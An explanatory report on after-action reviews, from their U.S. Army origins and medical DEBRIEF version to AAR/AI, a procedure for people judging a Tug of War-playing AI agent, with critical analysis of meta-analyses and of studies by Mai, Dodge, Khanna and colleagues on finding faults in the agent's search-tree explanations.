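It is hard to tell who won a mock battle, because nobody fires live ammunition. Before the 1970s, the Army left the decision to human umpires. *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999), a history published by the Army's research institute for the behavioural sciences, describes how umpires judged whether an assault had succeeded from factors such as the attackers' numbers, speed and noise. Well after the battle, the senior umpire lectured the soldiers on the outcome and their mistakes. Soldiers often resented and doubted these critiques because they rested largely on opinion.

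The replacement combined an older interviewing method with new equipment. During the Second World War, the military historian S. L. A. Marshall gathered soldiers soon after the fighting and used questions to lead them through the battle as a group. He and his colleagues conducted more than 2,000 such interviews in Europe alone. The new equipment objectively recorded who had hit whom. The Army introduced one system for infantry squads in 1973. Each soldier wore a numbered helmet and had a telescope on his rifle. To shoot an opponent, he read the number through the telescope, fired a blank and reported the number to a controller, who passed it to a controller on the other side. During early trials of such systems, soldiers began meeting of their own accord to work out what had happened.

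Casualty records show the result of a battle but often not the reason for it. In one experiment, researchers posted an observer on the far side of exposed ground that infantry squads had to cross. The observer usually heard conventionally trained squads coming and saw most of their soldiers before the first one crossed. When squads had trained through simulated combat and reviews, the observer usually heard nothing and saw very few soldiers beforehand. These squads also succeeded more often and suffered fewer casualties. The observer's notes helped explain that success, but the researchers tested the training programme as a whole, not the reviews separately.

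### What the leader prepares

The Army distinguishes formal from informal reviews in *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013). An informal review needs almost no equipment. After destroying an enemy observation post, for example, a squad might talk through the fight using pine cones to represent its members. Leaders plan a formal review six to eight weeks before the exercise. A platoon's review takes about 30 to 45 minutes, and a battalion's about two hours.

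The leader of a formal review is typically a trainer who watched the exercise without taking part. Before the exercise begins, the leader reads the unit's orders, the training objectives and the Army's published standards for each task. The leader also decides which events will be critical and where to stand to see them. During the exercise, observers note the time, place and people involved in each event so that they can merge their notes into a single account.

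Afterwards, the leader chooses a few events to discuss and prepares maps, recordings or charts. Less detail is sometimes more useful. Morrison and Meliza point out that a group could spend 15 minutes watching a replay to discover that only two of a platoon's four tanks had fired, when a table of rounds fired would show this immediately.

### A tank exercise, step by step

Morrison and Meliza give a fictional example in which one tank platoon fails to provide covering fire for another. The second platoon has to cross an open area, where the enemy destroys it. The table follows the sequence in the Army's manual and adds some invented details to complete the example.

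| Step | What the group does | The tank exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction and rules | The leader explains the procedure and asks for open discussion without blame. | Anyone may speak, whatever their rank. |
| Training objectives | The leader restates the tasks that the unit was practising. | Coordinate movement with covering fire. |
| Commander's mission and intent | The unit establishes what should have happened. | First Platoon should have been ready to fire before Second Platoon crossed. |
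| Opposing commander's mission and intent | The other side explains its plan. | Its tanks waited among trees to ambush anyone in the open. |
| Relevant doctrine and tactics | The group recalls the approved way to do the task. | One platoon stays in position to fire while the other moves. |
| What happened | Participants reconstruct events from several points of view. | Second Platoon crossed without cover. A First Platoon driver says that his platoon was still on the road. |
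| Why it happened and how to improve | Participants look for causes and propose changes. | A timeline shows that First Platoon made several long halts. Second Platoon never checked that it had arrived. In future, the moving platoon will wait for a radio call. |
| Closing summary | The leader reviews the main points and links them to further training. | The company adds the radio call to its standard procedures and repeats the exercise. |

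The full sequence also includes optional issues, and the group can raise safety at any stage. The handbook for trainers at the Army's Joint Readiness Training Center, a large exercise centre in Louisiana, suggests spending a quarter of the time on what happened, a quarter on why, and half on how to fix it.

In the example, the platoon that suffered the loss did not cause the original delay. An umpire who had watched only Second Platoon might have criticised how it crossed the open ground without realising that First Platoon had arrived late. The Army therefore asks leaders to collect accounts from people in different positions, including the opposing force where possible.

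### Why participants do most of the talking

The U.S. Army makes the review a discussion because, according to its guide, soldiers learn and remember more when they discover for themselves what happened and why. A critique, by contrast, provides only one viewpoint and discourages people from speaking candidly. Morrison and Meliza add that participants' memories are an essential source of information, and that people may become defensive when lectured about their errors.

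The leader therefore asks open-ended questions, such as why a platoon opened fire as soon as it saw the enemy, and leaves the unit to reach its own conclusions. Many leaders find this difficult. Salter and Klein (2007), in *After Action Reviews*, compared 40 platoon and company reviews at the training centre with the Army's standard. Most leaders knew the steps, but even many of the best slipped into lecturing, often because they had prepared slides and felt obliged to cover them all. One leader asked whether the unit had taken any detainees and still went on to discuss detainee operations after hearing that it had not.

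The effective leaders asked someone to talk them through an event, then waited in silence until a soldier answered. They also got more from the unit's self-assessment when they started with the lowest-ranking soldiers. If senior people spoke first, the others struggled to add anything new.

Salter and Klein also cite an earlier study of six videotaped reviews, in which leaders made 1,959 comments and asked only 354 questions. Units participated most where leaders asked the most questions, although leaders may also find it easier to question a talkative unit. The Army has nonetheless kept the method, and its new manual on reviews, which its training directorate announced in *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025), still emphasises self-discovery.

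### DEBRIEF, a version for medical training

Medical trainers also use reviews, especially after simulated emergencies. Sawyer and colleagues developed a version with seven steps whose initials spell DEBRIEF, and Dodge and colleagues later based their procedure for AI agents on it:

1. **Define** the rules.
2. **Explain** the objectives.
3. **Benchmark** performance.
4. **Review** what was supposed to happen.
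5. **Identify** what happened.
6. **Examine** why.
7. **Formalize** learning.

Suppose a hospital team practises treating a cardiac arrest on a mannequin. The trainer sets out the rules and objectives, then names a benchmark, such as a time limit for the first electric shock. The team reviews its plan and finds that the shock came a minute late. When it examines why, two nurses say they both went to fetch drugs, each assuming the other would bring the defibrillator. To formalize what it has learned, the team decides to assign that job at the start of every shift.

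The steps closely follow the Army's sequence. The main differences are that the performance standard has its own step and that no step covers an opposing commander's plan.

### Evidence that reviews improve performance

The best evidence on reviews comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Their measure of the benefit is $d$, the difference between average performance with and without a review, measured in standard deviations.

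Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), combined 46 samples from 31 studies and found that debriefs improved performance, with an average effect size of 0.67. They counted an activity as a debrief only if participants actively helped work out the lessons, the purpose was improvement without punishment, the discussion covered specific events, and the information came from more than one source. These criteria excluded coaches' lectures, performance appraisals and private diaries.

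The performance measures included simulator results, game scores, hospital records, experts' ratings and self-ratings. The average benefit was 0.58 on objective measures and 1.07 on subjective ones, so some of the improvement may reflect generous ratings. Although the Army invented the method, 28 of the 46 samples were medical. Forty involved simulated tasks rather than real work.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe the overall result as a 25% improvement. The percentages they report match a shift in rank. With a benefit of 0.67, the average person or team with a debrief would outperform about 75% of those without one, instead of 50%. The 25% figure does not mean that teams finished a quarter faster or made a quarter fewer errors.

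A later and larger meta-analysis, Keiser and Arthur's *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (2021), found a somewhat greater benefit. It combined 61 studies of 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and reported an average improvement of 0.79 across several kinds of outcome. The two analyses probably share many studies, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

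### What makes a review work better

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also looked for conditions that increase the benefit. Several of the apparent differences between conditions depend on three samples with extremely large effects, between 2.83 and 4.71.

| Type of debrief | Samples | Average benefit | Without the three largest effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All debriefs | 46 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Team debrief aimed at the team, scored by team performance | 10 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
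| Team debrief aimed at the team, scored by individual performance | 6 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| With a facilitator | 34 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Without a facilitator | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Highly structured | 13 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Moderately structured | 18 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| With recordings or other electronic aids | 33 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Without such aids | 6 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli conclude that debriefs work best when the participants, the purpose and the performance measure are aligned, as when a team discusses teamwork and researchers then score the whole team. But most of that advantage disappears when the largest effects are excluded. Facilitators may help, as the Army assumes, but only two of the samples compared had no facilitator. Strict scripts showed little sign of working better than moderately structured discussions, and electronic aids made no clear difference. The average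 session lasted 18 minutes, and longer sessions did not produce significantly larger benefits.

The underlying studies have weaknesses that removing extreme results cannot fix. In 29 of the 46 samples, researchers compared people only with their own earlier performance, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. The other 17 used a separate comparison group and found a similar benefit, which suggests that practice does not explain all of the improvement. But many studies did not assign people at random, and teams that received a debrief might have done better anyway. As in some studies of explanations, part of the benefit could also come from the extra time spent thinking about the task.

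Only two of the 31 studies were unpublished, and studies that find no benefit are less likely to reach a journal. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli calculated that 108 missing studies with null results would bring the average effect below 0.2, so it is unlikely that there is no benefit at all. But only 16 such studies would bring the average below 0.5. In an evidence summary for teachers, the Australian Catholic University gave this meta-analysis a modest quality rating because the studies varied in quality and their results differed widely.

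### Improving one's own performance and judging someone else's

In these studies, people reviewed their own performance, and researchers measured how well they did the task afterwards. The studies did not measure whether people became better at reviewing someone else's performance to decide whether to rely on that person.

People can improve after a review even if they misunderstand what went wrong. The tank company might blame First Platoon's halts on slow drivers when a map error caused them. Its new rule about waiting for a radio call would still protect the next platoon to cross open ground. But a commander using the review to decide whether to trust First Platoon with another mission would wrongly conclude that its drivers were slow. Salter and Klein describe the result of a good review as more a picture of what the unit decides to do better next time than of ground truth.

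The conditions that make a debrief useful to participants may also be missing when an outsider makes the judgement. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli excluded performance appraisals because people share less information and become more defensive when a judgement may have consequences for them. A driver at an Army review can explain why he stopped, but an outsider working from a recording has to infer the reason. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also say researchers do not yet know why debriefs work. If debriefs work by clarifying goals, increasing confidence or building a shared understanding within a team, they may not help someone who will never perform the task.

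A test of judgement would have to compare people's conclusions with an independent standard. Morrison and Meliza describe a procedure by Mirabella, Siebold and Love that partly does this. Members of a planning group first rate their group's performance separately, then discuss their differences and agree on a set of ratings. To check those ratings, trained observers can complete the same form, and people who receive the group's work can rate its quality and timeliness. Early trials were encouraging, but Mirabella and colleagues concluded that the procedure still needed formal validation.

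## Adapting the after-action review to judge an AI agent

AAR/AI (After-Action Review for AI) is a seven-step procedure in which a person reviews an agent's decisions to work out when to rely on it. Researchers at Oregon State University developed it after their four-tower experiment, in which no type of explanation clearly outperformed the others.

Looking back on this work, Dodge and colleagues write that participants had to devise their own way of using the explanations while also trying to understand the agent. A person facing a 40-round game, with a tree of possible futures for every round, must decide where to look, what to compare and when to stop. The researchers hypothesised that people would use explanations better if they had a procedure to follow.

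Their retrospective says this idea came from a study with 22 participants. But the full report of that study says its participants were already using AAR/AI, and an 11-person study had used it earlier. Neither study measured how much effort people spend devising a method, so the rationale is only a plausible interpretation of what the researchers saw.

The group considered several methods that organisations use to assess people's work. They chose the Army's after-action review because it has a logical structure and a long record, and because people can use it during a task as well as at the end.

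### The rules of Tug of War

The researchers tested the procedure on Tug of War, the two-lane game in which players buy buildings that produce troops. Each player has a base, called a nexus, at the end of each lane. A player wins by destroying either of the opponent's nexuses. If all four survive 40 rounds, the player whose nexus has the lowest health loses.

A player receives 100 minerals per round, the game's currency, plus 75 for each *pylon* owned. Pylons become more expensive with each purchase, and three is the limit. The three types of troops beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors:

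| Troop | Cost of its building | Beats |
|---|---|---|
| Marine | 50 | Immortal |
| Baneling | 75 | Marine |
| Immortal | 200 | Baneling |

With two pylons, a player earns 250 minerals per round, enough for five marine buildings or for one immortal building and one marine building. Every building produces one soldier in each later wave, so a purchase affects the rest of the game. Players choose at the same time, can buy buildings in only one lane per round, and cannot control the troops. A player who misjudges which lane is in danger may therefore not see the damage for several rounds.

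### One decision through the seven steps

A *facilitator*, who runs the session, explains the game and the agent's objective. The assessor then repeats steps 3 to 6, which the researchers call the inner loop. Step 7 comes once, at the end.

The example in the table comes from *Why did my AI agent lose?*, in which Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues describe an invented user reviewing a game that their real agent lost. In round 11, the opponent bought nine marines in the bottom lane. The assessor is now reviewing the agent's decision in round 12. This report adds the final step and the answer about delegation to complete the example.

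| Step | What happens | Round 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | The facilitator explains the game and the session. | Each player can buy in one lane per round. |
| 2. Explain the agent's objectives | The facilitator says what the agent is trying to achieve. | Destroy either enemy nexus. |
| 3. Review what was supposed to happen | The assessor says what should happen next. | The agent should buy something in the bottom lane, where it faces nine new marines. |
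| 4. Identify what happened | The assessor watches the replay and describes it. | The agent bought in the top lane. |
| 5. Examine why | The assessor suggests a reason and notes anything good, bad or interesting. Only then does the facilitator reveal the agent's explanation. | First guess: the agent is racing to win the top lane before it loses the bottom one. The search tree gives most purchases, in both lanes, a 98% to 99% chance of winning, so the agent seems to underestimate the threat. |
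| 6. Formalize learning from the decision | The assessor says whether to let the agent make such decisions and what to change. | Do not rely on it when its weaker lane is under threat. Train it on more games of this kind. |
| 7. Formalize learning overall | The assessor answers a questionnaire about the whole session. | The agent may be overconfident whenever it is far ahead in one lane. |

The explanation comes late so that assessors have to commit to their own view first. Dodge and colleagues wanted people to second-guess the agent. They cite education research in which students who explained worked examples to themselves learned more, but did not test the effect of the delay separately.

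*Keeping It "Organized and Logical"* (Mai, Khanna and colleagues, 2020), the first paper on AAR/AI, gives the exact questions. The first is what the assessor thinks "should happen in the next three rounds". With this wording, the assessor may say what a good player would do or what this agent will probably do. If the agent then does something else, the first kind of answer suggests that the agent made a bad decision, while the second suggests that the assessor does not yet understand the agent. A later version of the form has narrower questions, such as whether the agent will make any marines, which clearly call for a prediction.

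Assessors write their notes on index cards so that they don't have to rely on memory. The Army also records observations on cards, but the headings "good", "bad" and "interesting" come from a professional StarCraft commentator's analysis of AlphaStar, an AI that plays StarCraft II. Mai and colleagues also suggest using the cards to compare different assessors' verdicts, and Dodge and colleagues propose publishing the cards with the system as a record of how people checked it.

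### What changes from the original review

AAR/AI replaces the Army's team with one assessor, who did not take part in the events and wants to decide whether to rely on the agent. The assessor cannot question the agent as the team could question a soldier. The only account of the agent's reasoning is the explanation that its designers built, which may leave out relevant parts.

The assessor also loses the other participants' points of view, so the questions have to prompt one person to consider the decision from several angles. They still cannot supply facts that only another witness would know.

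AAR/AI follows DEBRIEF, the medical version of the review, but splits the final step in two, one part for each decision and one for the whole session. It also drops the step that sets a performance benchmark and uses the assessor's own expectation as the standard instead. This suits tasks with no single correct action, but it makes the result depend on how well the assessor knows the task. Only 46% of the participants in the first study had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours.

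Finally, soldiers can act on their answer to "what to change" in the next exercise, but an assessor usually cannot retrain the agent. The assessor's answer instead serves as advice to the agent's developers and as a check on whether the assessor has understood the problem.

### Trying to prove the agent wrong

Dodge and colleagues treat the search tree as the agent's theory of how the game will unfold. The assessor tries to *falsify* this theory, which in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense means showing that its predictions are false. This is possible because the tree contains specific predictions about what each side will buy and which troops will be on the field.

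Other parts of the tree are harder to check. The agent rates each purchase $a$ by the opponent's most damaging reply $b$:

$$V(a) = \min_b V(a,b)$$

Mai and colleagues print a tree for round 22 of one game. It shows four replies to the agent's best purchase. These would leave the agent with a 16%, 50%, 53% or 65% chance of winning, and the purchase is rated at the lowest of these, 16%. The next three purchases are rated at 11%, 8% and 8%. An assessor can confirm that the agent picked the best of these poor options. But a neural network produces the estimates at the far end of the tree, and the diagram does not show how. Dodge and colleagues compare these estimates to axioms, and the ratings calculated from them to theorems. Several participants would not accept the estimates, and one asked where the percentages came from.

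A wrong prediction about the opponent's purchase is also weaker evidence of a fault than it may seem. In round 11, the agent predicted that the opponent would buy one immortal, but the opponent bought nine marines. The agent's main line of play shows the reply it considers most damaging, as a cautious assumption for planning rather than a forecast. If its estimates are right, any other reply should leave it at least as well off. The assessor therefore needs to check whether the marines left the agent worse off than it predicted. They probably did, since the opponent gained the upper hand in the bottom lane and later won there. This suggests that either the agent's estimates were wrong or its search, which does not cover every possible reply, missed a strong one.

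A wrong prediction about how a fight will end is more direct evidence against the agent's model of the game. But a single wrong prediction is weak evidence, because the model predicts only one outcome for fights that involve chance.

An assessor can sometimes find a problem without waiting for the next round. In round 13 of the same game, the agent's two highest-rated purchases differed by one marine, the cheapest unit. The agent gave one a 98.7% chance of winning and the other 0.5%. Such a large difference is suspicious, although the tree does not show which of the agent's networks caused it.

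### Study One: thinking aloud with paper diagrams

In the first study, Mai and colleagues asked 11 students to review a game that the agent lost. All were familiar with real-time strategy games, and none had taken a class in AI or machine learning. Each student worked with a facilitator for up to two hours and thought aloud. There was no time to review all 22 decisions, so the students watched three rounds at a time and received a printed search tree for the third. An extra loop for the final round brought the total to eight loops.

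Many participants said the questions kept their thinking organised or logical. Only one said the procedure did not help, because they already understood the agent from experience with similar games. Some found the questions repetitive, and one felt able to remember events without writing them down. Another found the cards useful for looking back at the agent's mistakes.

The researchers sorted 750 responses by the kind of information they contained. When they asked what should happen, 58% of the responses concerned what could happen. When they asked what to change, 49% concerned how to achieve a different result. Mai and colleagues consider this variety a strength of the procedure, because looking at a problem from several perspectives may help people solve it. But people will produce much the same pattern if they just answer the question they are asked, and Dodge and colleagues concede that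 the wording may explain some of it.

There is little sign in the same counts that the search tree made people talk more about how the agent works. When people were asked why things had happened, 24% of responses were about the agent's internal model before they saw the tree, and 14% were after. The comparison is rough because the first question asked about the rounds and the second about the agent's actions.

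Mai and colleagues also graded the participants' understanding with Bloom's taxonomy, a six-level scale that teachers use to classify learning. Every participant reached level 5, evaluation, at least once, and all but one reached level 6, which involves creating a new point of view. The levels describe kinds of thinking, so a person can reach them with a mistaken judgement. For example, the researchers illustrate level 6 with a participant who suggested saving some minerals every round, but who was also certain that the agent was trying to destroy the enemy's bottom nexus. The tree could not support that certainty, because it extended only two rounds ahead and showed no long-term plan. Several other participants made the same mistake.

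### Study Two: a full tree against its top layer

For the second study, Dodge and colleagues recruited 22 students with similar backgrounds and randomly assigned 11 to each of two explanations. One group could explore the search tree on a computer. The other saw only its top layer, which showed the current state, the possible purchases and a value for each. This imitated the explanation that a model-free agent could give. Both groups watched the same agent make the same decisions, so differences in the agent's play could not explain differences between the groups. Both also used the review procedure, but the researchers shortened step 6 to the question about changes. They dropped the question that AAR/AI is meant to answer, which is whether participants would let the agent decide for them.

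The agent won this game in round 37. The researchers chose seven rounds that strongly affected the result and gave participants two minutes to study each explanation. They then counted the written statements that clearly drew on an explanation and not just on the replay or the participant's knowledge of the game.

| Statements based on the explanation | Top layer only (model-free) | Full tree (model-based) |
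|---|---|---|
| Observations | 7 | 23 |
| Inferences about the agent | 9 | 16 |
| Bug reports | 4 | 9 |
| **Total** | **20** | **48** |
| People who made at least one | 5 of 11 | 10 of 11 |

The content of the bug reports differed too. The model-free group objected to the agent's strategy in all four of its reports, for instance by asking why the agent had not spent its remaining minerals. In some of its reports, the model-based group challenged a specific prediction, such as the number of marines the opponent would send. Only the full tree displayed such predictions, so only the model-based group could check them.

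These counts are good evidence that people will use the extra information in a search tree. They are weaker evidence that the tree helps people judge the agent, because a larger explanation gives people more to comment on, and nobody scored the statements for accuracy. The "bug report" category also includes statements that the explanation was confusing. The totals are uncertain too, because the table adds up to 68 statements but the article says elsewhere that 50 responses qualified. Some responses may have counted more than once, though the article does not say so.

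The number of people who made at least one statement is a safer measure, since one talkative participant cannot inflate it. Dodge and colleagues did not test the difference because they considered the study too small for a meaningful comparison. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.06 for 10 of 11 against 5 of 11, so the difference is suggestive but could still be due to chance.

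Of the 21 participants with usable screen recordings, ten only moved around the tree diagram and zoomed in or out, so they saw only the branches that the researchers had chosen to display at the start. Four people in the model-based group expanded several of the top-rated futures and then scanned up and down to compare them.

Fifteen participants also rated their workload. The median rating for mental demand was lower with the full tree (11 versus 14.5), but the median for frustration was higher (9 versus 3). With so few ratings, these differences need testing in a larger study.

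### What studies of this size can support

A study of 11 people can reveal common problems. If a difficulty affects one person in five, the chance that at least one of 11 participants will run into it is

$$1 - 0.8^{11} \approx 0.91$$

It is much less useful for ruling problems out. If none of the 11 participants has a particular difficulty, the true rate could still be as high as 24%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Both figures hold only if the participants resemble the intended users, which is doubtful when students stand in for professionals such as test pilots.

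The two studies give reasonable evidence that people without training in AI can complete the procedure, that some of them can use a search tree to check an agent's predictions, and that the tree's initial layout matters. The studies also identified problems that designers can fix, including repetitive questions and symbols that people found hard to tell apart.

Neither study can show that the review improves anyone's judgement, because every participant used it. Study Two compared two explanations within the review. People given the same trees and time, but no questions, might have noticed just as much. Khanna and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the effect of AAR/AI requires comparing results with and without it, and they later ran such a comparison with 65 people.

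### Later adaptations

In the early studies, researchers chose the decisions for participants to review, but an assessor with a real agent has to find them first. Tabatabai and colleagues, from the same group, addressed this in 2021 by applying the review at three levels. The assessor first studies charts of the whole game, which show the health of each nexus, the balance of troops and the agent's estimated chances of winning. The assessor then picks a suspicious moment, reviews the decision made there, and opens the search tree to look for the cause.

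The researchers' invented user finds the trouble in rounds 11 to 13 this way, starting from a sudden drop in the health of the agent's bottom nexus. The example shows how the tool could work, but the researchers wrote it knowing what was in the game, and they report no test of whether real users would pick the same rounds. The charts could also draw attention away from faults that did no visible damage in the game under review.

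A version of the tool is available through XAITK, an online collection of explainable AI software. According to XAITK's *After Action Review for AI (AARfAI)*, the tool's developers believe its benefits apply to other domains, but the interface works only with Tug of War.

Gu, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review*, use the review for its original purpose, improving a team. They call their version an After-Action Explanation. A person and an AI agent build a house together in Minecraft, review what happened, and try again. Unlike an AAR/AI assessor, the person took part in the events and can change their behaviour in the next round.

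Gu and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built two pieces of software. The first is a browser-based version of the building task that records events and video and includes two agents, one that follows a decision tree and one that uses a language model. The second is a review tool that plays the person's and the agent's views side by side, marks the agent's decision points on a timeline, and lets the person ask GPT-4 questions. For example, if the agent kept chopping wood after the person had enough for the whole house, the person could pause there and ask which phase of its decision tree the agent was in.

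This chat partly makes up for the agent's inability to answer questions, but the answers come from GPT-4, a separate model. GPT-4 cannot see the video and works from a description of the mission and a log of events. For the decision-tree agent, the log includes the active branch, so a person can check an answer against the rule the agent followed. For the language-model agent, the log contains its conversation with the person, which may not show why it acted. Gu and colleagues cite two earlier projects in which language models often made mistakes when explaining robots' logs.

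The researchers have not yet reported a test of the tool with users. In their planned experiment, people would complete three rounds of building, with or without the review tool between rounds, and the researchers would measure how well the team worked. They could also introduce random errors into what the agent perceives, decides or does, and ask people to work out why it behaved unexpectedly. They would know the cause of each error, so they could score people's diagnoses in addition to measuring the team's speed.

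## A controlled test of AAR/AI: finding faults in a game-playing agent

In 2022, Khanna and colleagues published the first comparison of people who used AAR/AI with people who did not. They showed 65 people the same game and search-tree explanations, had about half of them use AAR/AI, and counted how many of ten known errors in the agent's reasoning each person found.

### Participants, agent and explanation

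All participants had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours and had never taken a class in AI or machine learning. They represented people like the test pilot, who know the task but not how the agent works, although ten hours is little experience for an expert. Forty-four were students, and the median age was 24. Coin flips assigned 33 people to the review group and 32 to the comparison group. Each received a $20 gift card.

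Because of the pandemic, the researchers ran the two-hour sessions over Zoom with people at home, usually about two at a time. *Doing Remote Controlled Studies with Humans*, by Dikkala, Khanna and colleagues, describes the precautions. The researchers could not standardise screens and internet connections, or keep children and phones away, so they put quiz questions into the tutorial, such as how many objects were visible on the left of the screen, and followed each person's activity on a live dashboard. They excluded one further participant who stayed inattentive. Distractions at home would have affected both groups, so they were more likely to hide a difference between them than to create one.

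The participants watched a replay of a Tug of War game that the agent lost. Khanna and colleagues call the agent's three learned parts the *action ranking function*, which shortlists purchases, the *transition function*, which predicts the next state, and the *leaf evaluation function*, which estimates how the game will end.

According to XAITK, the agent trained against another agent until it usually won, then against a copy of itself until it usually won again, and so on. It played competently, but its reasoning still contained errors.

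The leaf evaluation consists of eight probabilities that add up to 100%. For each of the four nexuses, it gives the probability that the nexus will be destroyed and the probability that the game will reach the 40-round limit with that nexus having the lowest health. The agent's chance of winning is the sum of the four probabilities for the opponent's nexuses. The display showed all eight as coloured bars.

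Both groups saw only a small part of the search tree, covering five of the 20 purchases the agent had searched: the two it rated highest, the two it rated lowest and the one in the middle. Participants could zoom in and collapse branches but could not open new ones. The researchers wanted everyone to start from the same material and chose a portion that included every fault they planned to score. They acknowledge that this made the task less realistic. An assessor with the full tree would first have to find the right branches, and the experiment does not show whether AAR/AI helps with that.

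### The ten faults

The researchers wrote scripts to search the agent's predictions for objective errors, such as violations of the game's rules, and checked the results by hand. They chose ten faults in the trees for rounds 8 and 15, five in predicting states and five in valuing them.

A participant could catch one state-prediction fault by counting. The opponent had one building that produces immortals, and each building produces one soldier per round, but the agent predicted that the opponent would have two immortals in the next state.

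In one valuing fault, the agent gave very different estimates for two similar purchases: a more than 99% chance of winning with one new marine building, but a 0.1% chance with two. One extra marine building should not turn a near-certain win into a near-certain loss, so a participant could catch this fault by comparing neighbouring rows.

None of the ten faults was in the action ranking function. A serious error there would remove a good purchase from the search, and the tree does not show the purchases the agent discarded.

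In pilot sessions, people rarely found the agent's errors in their original form. Khanna and colleagues feared that nobody in either group would find any, so they exaggerated nine of the ten faults by editing the displayed numbers. In the valuing example, they changed the predicted outcome from a win in the top lane to a loss in the bottom lane. For another fault, they raised the predicted number of marines in a lane to 21, although the agent had only four marine buildings there.

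Some of these edits changed what a participant had to find. In one valuing fault, the agent predicted a win although its own bottom nexus had no health left, which would already have ended the game. The researchers had set that health to zero, and they do not mention having the network value the edited state. If it did not, the agent's prediction was for a state in which the nexus was still standing. A participant who noticed the contradiction had read the display carefully, but the researchers had created part of that contradiction.

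Khanna and colleagues reply that both groups saw the same exaggerated faults, and that the results showed no pattern related to the size of the exaggeration. Using the same faults for both groups keeps the comparison fair, but it does not show how often people would find such errors in an unedited tree. The pilots suggest they rarely would.

### What differed between the groups

All participants began with a 30-to-40-minute tutorial. The researcher explained the game, said that the agent would lose, and asked them to find "problems" in its actions. Anything they thought was a problem counted as one. The replay then paused at rounds 8 and 15, and participants spent 10 to 40 minutes on each decision.

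| Stage | Comparison group | Review group |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the action | Predict the lane and the types of purchase | The same |
| After seeing the action | Describe what the agent did | Describe it, say why the agent did it, and say what they would change |
| Reporting a problem in the tree | Click on its location, give a rating and describe it | Click on its location, give a rating, and answer "what", "why" and "what changes" |
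| Naming problems | No labels | Optional label in the participant's own words |
| Order of work | Move freely between rows of the tree | Choose any row, but finish it before starting another |

Once people in the review group had marked a row as finished, they could look at it again but could not change their answers.

The comparison group therefore did a good part of the review. The tutorial covered the first two of the seven steps for everyone, and both groups predicted the agent's action and described what it did. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues later wrote in *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* that they did not isolate the effect of asking for a prediction first. If predicting first helps people find faults, it helped both groups, so the experiment understates the benefit of the full procedure.

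Both groups had the explanations, so the experiment tests a way of working through a search tree and cannot show whether the tree itself is useful. A third group without explanations would not have solved this, because these faults were errors in the agent's predictions. Someone who had seen only the replay could not have pointed to an immortal that the agent wrongly expected.

### How the researchers scored the reports

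A participant could earn two points for each fault, one for marking its location and one for describing it. A partly correct description earned half a point. If someone reported the same fault several times, only the best location and the best description counted. The two measures were:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{points}}{2 \times 10} \qquad\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{points}}{2 \times \text{number of reports}}$$

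Suppose a participant submits 12 reports and locates and fully describes three of the ten faults. She earns 6 points, so her recall is 6/20 = 0.30 and her precision is 6/24 = 0.25. If she had located the third fault but described it wrongly, she would have 5 points, a recall of 0.25 and a precision of 0.21.

This precision is stricter than the usual kind because repeating a fault lowers it as much as a false alarm does. Suppose that five of her 12 reports were correct, but two of those five repeated faults she had already reported. Ordinary precision would be 5/12, or 0.42, but hers is still 3/12, or 0.25.

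Precision also depends on the researchers' list. Participants got no credit for identifying a real weakness that was not among the ten faults, even though they had been told that anything they considered a problem was one. Khanna and colleagues deliberately left the word undefined because programmers looking for bugs have no one to confirm which suspicious lines of code are wrong. They accept that a definition would probably have changed the success rates.

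Two researchers independently scored the same fifth of the data, agreed on about 81% of it, and divided the other four-fifths between them. They could probably tell which group a report came from, since the review group's form had more questions. Giving three answers instead of one also gave that group more chances to mention the right detail. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore reflect what people wrote down rather than what they noticed, although half of the points were for location.

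### Results

| Measure | Review group | Comparison group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per person | 13.2 | 6.3 | < 0.0001 |
| Recall, all faults | 0.233 | 0.080 | < 0.0001 |
| Recall, predicting states | 0.258 | 0.086 | < 0.001 |
| Recall, valuing states | 0.208 | 0.075 | 0.004 |
| Precision, all faults | 0.179 | 0.116 | 0.046 |
| Precision, predicting states | 0.122 | 0.078 | 0.12 |
| Precision, valuing states | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.24 |

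People in the review group found the equivalent of 2.3 complete faults each on average, compared with 0.8 in the comparison group. The difference in recall is 1.12 standard deviations, which is large for a study of this kind. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published statistics, is about 9 to 22 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

The evidence on precision is much weaker. The difference is half a standard deviation, and its confidence interval runs from almost nothing to about 12 percentage points. If a few reports had been different, it might not have been statistically significant. Khanna and colleagues stress that people who report more problems usually become less precise, so an improvement in both measures is impressive. With twice as many reports, even unchanged precision would have been a good result. But somebody has to read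 the reports, and the number that earned no credit also roughly doubled, from about 5.5 per person to about 11.

Most of the gain in recall seems to come from the number of reports, since the review group submitted 2.1 times as many as the comparison group. If those reports had found faults at the same rate as the comparison group's, average recall would have risen from 0.080 to about 0.17. Better reports would account for the remaining rise to 0.233. This split is rough because later reports tend to repeat earlier finds, but it suggests that AAR/AI mainly kept people looking for faults and reporting them. Even the review participant with the fewest reports submitted nine, more than at least three-quarters of the comparison group did.

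In 70 cases, members of the review group marked a location and then labelled it as not a problem. If the group's total of about 435 reports includes these entries, removing them would lower the average to about 11 reports per person and slightly raise the group's precision.

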